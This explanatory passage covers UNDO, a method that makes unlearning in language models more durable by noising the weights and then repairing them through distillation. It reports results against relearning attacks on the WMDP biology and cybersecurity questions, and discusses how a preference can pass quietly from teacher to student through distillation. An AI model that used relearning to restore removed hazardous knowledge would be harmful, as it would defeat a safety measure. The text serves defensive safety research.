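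Training a student from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's parameters $\theta$ and then repairs the model by distillation from the undamaged copy:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a parameter of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5 give $0.4\times0.8 - 0.06\times0.5 = 0.29$. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would spare a developer most of the work of building a filter.

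One possible reason a student doesn't learn Korean from its teacher but does pick up a preference for owls is that a language takes a great deal of information to learn. Outputs from a model that no longer uses Korean contain very little of that information, while a preference is a small shift that can leave traces in almost any text. If this is right, distillation should help to remove knowledge and complex skills, but developers can't rely on it to remove a disposition.

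The method also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In a test on arithmetic, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A second left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the resulting model relearned the removed skills more easily.

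On the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity, UNDO made unlearning in the open-weight model Gemma-2-2B more durable against seven kinds of relearning attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they distilled on too little text to repair the model fully, an amount equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A company with the full data and more computing power could test this explanation.
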